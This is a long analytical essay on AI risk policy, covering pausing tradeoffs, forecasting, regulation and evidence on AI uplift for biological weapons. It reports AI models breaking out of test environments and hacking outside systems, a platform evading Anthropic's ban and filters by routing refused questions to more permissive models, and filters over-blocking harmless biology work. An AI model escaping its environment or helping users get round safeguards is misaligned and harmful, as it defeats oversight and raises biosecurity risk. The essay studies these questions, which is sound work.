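Invented figures can illustrate the tradeoff in pausing AI development. Suppose AI will lead to a cure that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a pause delays it by one year. If an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 20 million people, the pause saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of the epidemic by more than 0.5 percentage points, which is a demanding test for a general pause. A narrow rule, such as requiring tests of a model's biological abilities before release, might delay the cure by only days, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

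Lost growth is a weaker example of irreversible harm than lost lives. If a rule sets the economy back by a year, people still reach each level of income a year later. The delay is a real loss, but it's irreversible mainly in the sense that nobody can get the year back.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Any such comparison requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a good enough estimate for the most extreme case, human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of earlier accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable past events or accepted theory to work from, so they have to rely on their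 own judgement.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A fairly worried expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried forecaster.

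Estimates that far apart can lead to opposite advice. In the invented example with a possible loss of 150,000, waiting was better than adopting if the probability of danger was above about 1 in 1,500. An official would therefore wait if they believed one expert's estimate of 1 in 100, but adopt if they believed another's estimate of 1 in 10,000.

The events are too rare for forecasters' track records to show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. A judge would have to compare around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead under a common scoring method.

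Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in words that others interpret differently. She pointed to Metaculus users' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022. Their combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

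That is good evidence that forecasting works for an event weeks away, when troops are already gathering at a border, but little evidence that it works for extinction by 2100. It does support using forecasts for nearer questions, such as when AI will pass a particular test, and Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that use.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, and should not restrict AI development based on a guess. A reader who commented below their essay objected that if the risk is unknown, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

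Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for biological and nuclear threats than for extinction by AI. Terrorists have attempted biological attacks, and researchers can test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real, and they do not class nuclear war as a speculative risk, a term they reserve for dangers whose true probability may turn out to be zero.

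### Stopping misuse after the model has answered

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organisations adapted. They argue that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse by building safeguards into the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on information unavailable to the model.

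Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive message. Marketing staff make the same requests, so a model that refused such requests would be of little use to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences, and they also work against criminals who write their own messages.

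Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological attacks mainly at the points where an attacker buys materials and orders DNA. They do not think a terrorist's use of a chatbot makes bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than looking up facts online makes it an internet risk. Restricting dangerous materials works against attackers whether they use a chatbot or search online.

They reject what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A country that relied on such limits would also be poorly prepared if somebody stole or leaked a model. Instead, they would improve early warning, fund research on how criminals actually use AI, and require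 developers to disclose more and report harmful incidents.

The phishing comparison is limited because defences that are good enough for frequent, small harms may be inadequate for rare, irreversible ones. A filter that catches 99% of 10,000 phishing emails lets 100 through, and the victims can usually change their passwords. If DNA screening catches 99% of people who could otherwise start an epidemic, a single person who gets through may kill millions.

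Several imperfect defences can be strong together. Suppose that DNA screening stops 90% of capable attackers and that a model's safeguards independently stop half. Together they would let through 5%, compared with 10% for screening alone. Safeguards may therefore be worth having even if clever criminals can evade them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards create friction for casual attackers, and AI help is likely to matter most to novices.

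Mandatory DNA screening also applies before harm occurs, so its supporters have accepted early governance and disagree mainly about who should bear the burden. Screening would place it on DNA suppliers, who know what a customer has ordered, whereas a model's developer can often only guess at a user's purpose. But the American screening bill had been stalled for months when Panjabi wrote about it, so some of the measures needed for resilience are not yet in place.

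### The argument in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's economic effects had so far looked normal, but disagreed about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers, and that the government may therefore need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied that such powers need an unusually strong justification. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. SB 53 is fairly ordinary by these standards because, although it acts early, it mostly requires disclosure and a legislature passed it. The June 2026 directive that barred non-US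 citizens from two Anthropic models was much more extraordinary, because officials imposed it without new legislation and most of the people it excluded had done nothing wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can misuse AI at once, without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. They also think that government evaluation before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, they expect restrictions to give defenders months at most, and they want governments to use that time to build defences.

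They explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government handles badly. Restricting a few companies is easier, and the president can often do it alone. The same difficulty weakens the case for relying on resilience, because if Congress fails to fund defences for another five years, the policy will in practice amount to waiting.

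In November, Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, joined Kapoor and Narayanan in founding a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake of treating the technology's progress as the only thing that matters. They also criticise people who would protect existing professions and institutions from any change.

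Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Bommasani does not seem to have changed sides by joining them. The California Report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers and researchers, all of which *AI as Normal Technology* had endorsed two months earlier. The remaining disagreement is about what to do if those measures produce alarming evidence. Supporters of agreed triggers would place stricter duties on developers, while Kapoor and Narayanan would mostly put more effort into defending likely targets.

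### When people learn only by using a technology

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours gradual adoption, assumed that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if harms are discovered only through use.

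His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The initial probability that AI is harmful is μ. Officials choose x, the share of possible uses in which AI is adopted in the first period. If AI is harmful, x is also the chance that they find out before the second period, so they learn for certain whether AI is harmful if they choose full use, and learn nothing if they choose none.

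The hypothetical technology described earlier, which spreads its harm evenly over time, fits Gans's model with b = 100, d = 750 and μ = 10%. Adopting it at once is worth 115 to officials who value both periods equally and can withdraw it after the first. Officials who wait learn nothing in this model, so they gain only the expected value of adopting it in the second period, which is 100 − 75 = 25.

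Learning through use also justifies taking larger risks. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below b/d, or about 13%. If officials can learn through use and then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to

2b/(d + b) = 200/850, or about 24%.

The advice changes if nobody can withdraw the technology from the uses that have adopted it. The value of adopting a share x in the first period is then

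25(1 + x) + 65x(1 − x)

The second term is the benefit of learning. The 65 is the expected net loss from a period of harmful use (10% × 650), x is the chance of discovering the harm, and 1 − x is the share of uses that officials can still protect. The best choice is to adopt about 69% in the first period, which is worth 56, compared with 50 for full adoption. (These figures come from Gans's expressions for expected welfare, because two formulas he derives from them in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

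In this model, irreversibility therefore makes an optimist more cautious, but it can make a pessimist less cautious. If μ were 15%, officials who could learn nothing would never adopt the technology, but those who could learn by using it should try it in about 44% of uses, even though they could not undo the trial.

This case for speed is much weaker for biological weapons. Gans assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial does little harm, but one successful attacker could start an epidemic whether a model had a thousand users or a billion. The epidemic might be the first clear sign of danger. If a technology causes its entire permanent loss of 1,500 in the first period, officials who discover the danger through use are too late to prevent the loss.

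Laboratory tests are also more promising for biological risks than for many social harms. Gans notes that tests before release work well for medicines and buildings, where the same processes operate in the test and in the world. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response, as students may do when AI can write their essays. Researchers can measure in a controlled trial whether an AI model helps novices grow a virus, though not how many people will want to use a virus as a weapon.

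Companies can still learn some things from how people use their models that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Anthropic found its five disclosed cases of biological misuse among its own customers, and could close their accounts because they were using its service. A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of that information, along with the ability to act on it.

Gans also shows that resilience can partly replace learning. If vaccines and other defences halved the damage in the example to 375, the expected loss from a period of harmful use would fall from 65 to 27.5, so it would matter less whether officials discovered the harm in time.

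### Whether early rules can be undone

Governments have sometimes repealed early rules, though a rule's effects can outlast it. If governments never repealed rules, adopting one early would itself be irreversible, and the argument from option value would count against doing so.

Biologists provided the most encouraging example. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, perhaps cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's danger, though they still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

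The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, began to relax them in 1978, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It could do this without a new law because the guidelines were conditions on research grants. Scientists had also kept working under the precautions, so they could collect evidence. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself.

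Nuclear power is the critics' preferred example. The United States approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, when it approved four reactors. The owners of two of them, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017. The other two, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Critics blame safety rules that kept growing, sometimes while a plant was half built. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that a public backlash is generally thought to have severely limited the technology in many countries.

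Regulation is only part of that story. American utilities were cancelling reactors by the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in construction costs from 1976 to 1987. Gans cites research by the economist Kevin Bryan suggesting that the industry's early choice of reactor designs put military needs ahead of safety and efficiency, so excessive caution was not the reason for that choice.

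By the time regulators approved Vogtle, many of the engineers and suppliers who had built the earlier plants were gone. Even after regulators lift a restriction, an industry may need decades to recover its skills. Disclosure rules for companies with over $500 million in revenue are unlikely to do that kind of damage. A lasting ban on open-weight models might, because academic researchers and small developers who depend on those models could leave the field.

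A repealed rule can leave technical damage behind. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. But software companies had already built weaker versions for foreign customers, and many websites kept supporting them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using the old, weak keys.

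A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress gave its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons a ten-year limit and let the ban lapse in 2004. It set similar limits on surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then repeatedly renewed those powers. The date did not guarantee in either case that legislators would decide on the evidence. A safeguard against irreversible harm could lapse because Congress was busy with something else.

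Legislators could agree in advance on what evidence would justify loosening a rule, just as others want to do for tightening one. For example, they might end a testing requirement if several large trials found that the latest models gave novices no useful help with dangerous laboratory work. They would need new trials as models improved.

Thresholds need similar flexibility. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the European Commission can change that number without a new act. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is in the statute, so only legislators can change it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous ones.

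Rules can also be too easy to undo. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### The American government's position

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". Borenstein and Peltz reported that he also rejected new global governance and said the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, drew the opposite conclusion from the meeting. He said company leaders were right to warn that governments could not leave the prevention of disaster to them.

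Six days later, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
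2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

These commitments apply before any catastrophe, so they are a form of early governance. Some go further than SB 53, which leaves outside evaluation optional. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

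The companies' recent record is a reason to doubt that promises are enough. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have insisted on a response, but only if the warnings had reached it.

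The administration has preferred cooperation to regulation in other ways. Vice President JD Vance praised that approach at the signing (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In August, leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

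This differs from what Narayanan and Kapoor propose. They consider transparency helpful however large the risk turns out to be, but outside researchers cannot examine a secret framework. The accord also concerns controls inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at DNA suppliers, hospitals and power grids.

California law may give the accord some force anyway. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company writes the promised outside audit into its framework and then skips it, the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

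## Whether AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely

AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely only if it helps someone overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. Most people in the debate accept that AI models now contain a great deal of biological knowledge. They disagree about whether would-be attackers lacked that knowledge or lacked things a chatbot cannot give them, such as materials and hands-on laboratory experience.

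### The stages between intent and a pandemic

Someone who wants to start a pandemic first needs to know which organisms could cause one and how scientists work with them. If the organism does not exist in nature, they also need a design for it. They then need materials and equipment, the laboratory skill to produce a living pathogen, and a release that starts an outbreak. Failing at any one stage usually stops the attempt.

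The overall chance of success is roughly the chance of passing each stage, multiplied together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone novice has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of then starting an outbreak. The overall chance is 1 in 5,000. A chatbot that supplied only knowledge could at most double it, to 1 in 2,500. If AI instead raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 2% to 10%, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to 1 in 1,000.

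AI help therefore matters most at the stage where most people fail. The stages overlap in practice, since someone who understands an experiment is more likely to carry it out properly. Still, a test result means little without knowing which stage was tested.

### What AI models know

The best-known test of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators. Its questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties, with any help except AI or colleagues, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models,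 notes that o3 beat 94% of the experts in their own fields.

The strict marking makes the gap look wider than it would in an ordinary exam. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time will get all six right about 22% of the time, and raising accuracy on each statement to 87% increases that to about 43%. So o3's lead could come from a fairly modest advantage on each statement, although it was an advantage over specialists.

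According to the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Developers still use the virology test on new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on those, so leaving out the questions with images does not seem to make the test easier for people.

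Current models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A novice would probably not know which hint to give.

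*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge novices can use. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments tried to solve difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

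*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even after a fourfold gain people were still wrong most of the time. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people weren't getting as much out of them as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards of early 2025 did little to stop a patient user.

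The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two earlier trials that found much less. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI, and found no significant difference in how workable they were. The RAND trial had only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Both trials also used models that are now several generations old.

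### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

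The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The group with AI could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters turned off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

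Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

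There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The range was again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents this as some reassurance that the effect was not large.

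Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. Other features may have made AI seem less useful than it can be. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than to follow in text.

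In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different explanation for the failures, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, so poor laboratory technique seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Many of the others had been following bad advice from a model.

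If 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on step was about 41%, compared with 21% for all 56 participants. At that rate, 23 people would have succeeded if all 56 had used a workable plan, nearly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a trial with current models could find a larger effect.

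The remaining laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The group using AI tended to do better, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Anthropic's pilot with eight people found no evidence of uplift. The British institute reported more striking results in late 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. However, someone with a workable protocol must still carry it out, and Active Site's trial shows that many people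 can fail at that stage.

### AI tools that design biology

Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, biological design tools learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California used one such tool, the Evo family of models, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion units of DNA from across the tree of life (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). The researchers built and tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The journal *Science* published the work in 2026.

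The designs resembled natural viruses more closely than some headlines implied. The researchers started from a well-studied virus that cannot infect people and gave the model extra training on thousands of its relatives. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, compares this to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem and then asking for a poem with the same plot and opening line. The blogger doubts that the viruses deserve to be called novel, but would still like researchers to stop before they make ones that do.

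The same research has medical uses. In November 2026, scientists reported the first treatment of a patient with AI-designed viruses, for a life-threatening bacterial infection (Words, 2026, *AI medicine breakthrough*). Banning the technique would therefore harm patients who could benefit from it, which is consistent with Sunstein's objection to precaution.

Only 16 of about 300 designs worked, so an attacker would have to build and test nearly 20 to get one that works. Design tools therefore mostly help people who already have a good laboratory. These viruses are also among the simplest known, with only 11 genes. A virus that spreads among humans has to get past an immune system, and nobody could safely or ethically test hundreds of candidates on people.

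Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Many of the others perform narrow tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, and are not necessarily dangerous. But academic groups often publish their tools openly, which leaves little chance to add safeguards later. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Because the model is open, others could try to train it on the missing data.

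Until recently, using these tools well took specialist training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now do some design work on their own, which opens the tools to more people. Agents also let experts try far more designs than before. This may matter more than the wider access, given how much laboratory work each design still needs.

### Anthropic's five cases of misuse

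Trials measure what volunteers can do, but not whether anyone with access to dangerous organisms is using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave the first detailed public evidence from a company's own records. It described five cases in which researchers evaded Anthropic's ban on users in their countries and used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons.

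In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute planned to carry out the proposed research, which would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. Its operator returned within days of a ban and set the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

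In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had provided mostly clerical help. The third researcher used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can poison people but cannot spread between them. Anthropic's filters mostly let that work through by design because they focus on known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

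None of the five cases involved an AI-assisted attack or a known plan for one. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Much of the research could help make vaccines or medicines, and the scientists might well have done it without Claude.

The cases are better evidence about who wants this help and how well safeguards work. Filters restricted the most sensitive requests, but one company's refusal provides little protection if another company's model will answer. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of this shows how often individuals without training seek similar help. Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples, and a user who asks a few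 questions and gives up would probably never become a case study.

### Showing danger and failing to rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. Anthropic later called this "a precautionary decision". OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

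The Active Site trial shows how the two standards can lead to different decisions from the same data. Suppose that a company considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task. The trial's plausible range for that increase ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Because the range includes 2, the trial neither shows that the models were dangerous nor rules it out. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the models without extra protections, while a company that wants evidence of safety would add them. If the threshold were a tripling instead, the trial would reassure both companies, because the whole range is below 3.

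Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 was similarly inconclusive. In a trial of planning, uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a smaller model that the company released without the stronger protections. A larger or better trial might have reduced the uncertainty at modest cost.

By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, had concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The uncertainty had shifted to whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that this one could not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company updated its threshold for new weapons in August, so its ratings before and after that date may not be strictly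 comparable.

The rating describes the model without its safeguards. Ordinary users get Fable, which has filters for biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The risk from the public version therefore depends on how well the filters work and on the information the model could provide without them.

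Filters also hinder honest researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filters had caught so much harmless work. They still barred sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology, where vaccine researchers and poison specialists work.

Anthropic is still judging its own model, and "meaningfully help" cannot be converted into a probability. But its move from uncertainty to a positive finding in 16 months is notable because the company has a great deal to lose from restrictions.

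### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial and to say how the results would change their view of the danger. Most of the 77 participants expected AI to help far more than it did, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

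| Median forecast of the share completing all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. This is a reason for some caution when experts predict what novices could do with AI, although 17 virologists and one trial are limited evidence.

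The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. After the 65 who took a second survey had learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2% and their answers moved closer together.

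The forecasters then considered a hypothetical later trial that found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. If the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, this increase of 0.4 percentage points over the original forecast adds $4 billion a year to the expected loss. A rule that prevented a quarter of the added risk would then be worth up to $1 billion a year. However, the forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

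As with forecasts of human extinction, there is no record of similar catastrophes from which to judge whether 0.005% or 1% is closer to the truth. These estimates are most useful for showing that the same forecasters would give higher ones if AI proved more helpful in the laboratory.

### The case that materials and skill remain the barrier

Sceptics can point to attackers who had knowledge and still failed. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, before its sarin attack. It had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work, yet its biological attacks caused no known casualties. A chatbot might have corrected some of the cult's errors, but it could not have done the laboratory work or guaranteed that the cult had a usable organism to start with.

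The Los Alamos pilot was based on a similar premise, that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from 2026, describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were only designs, and someone would still have to make one of the molecules before it could be used as a weapon. The article also reports that quite a few scientists consider current protections sufficient.

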